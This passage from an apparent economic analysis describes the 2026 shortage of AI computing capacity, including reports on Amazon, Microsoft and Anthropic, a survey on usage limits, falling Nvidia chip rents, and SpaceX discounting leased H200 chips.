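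There is strong evidence of a shortage during 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said in the summer that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026) reports that Microsoft turned away paying customers because it had run out of capacity. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic was struggling in October to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

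Some developers were shorter of computing capacity than others. Nick Patience (2026), a technology analyst, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These limits include the allowances in customers' plans, which developers may set to earn more money rather than because they lack capacity. Still, a threat to leave probably had less force against Anthropic than against OpenAI, which was offering large discounts to win business.

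The shortage began to ease in November, at least for smaller buyers of computing power. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% that month, mainly because of new supply. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, replied that rents were still rising sharply for large, closely connected groups of chips and falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000. The largest developers depend on the large groups, so lower average rents do not mean they had spare capacity.

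SpaceX's business shows how a supplier's bargaining position weakens when supply catches up with demand. Parekh reports that Anthropic, its biggest tenant, would not renew a lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX began offering them to other companies at about $5 an hour each, roughly 23% below the market rate. Six months earlier, it might have found a new tenant without a discount.

AI developers could face the same problem with their own customers. Anthropic's largely fixed computing commitments include $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. If demand fell short, the first row of the table would apply, and Anthropic would lose the full price of the work a departing customer took away.
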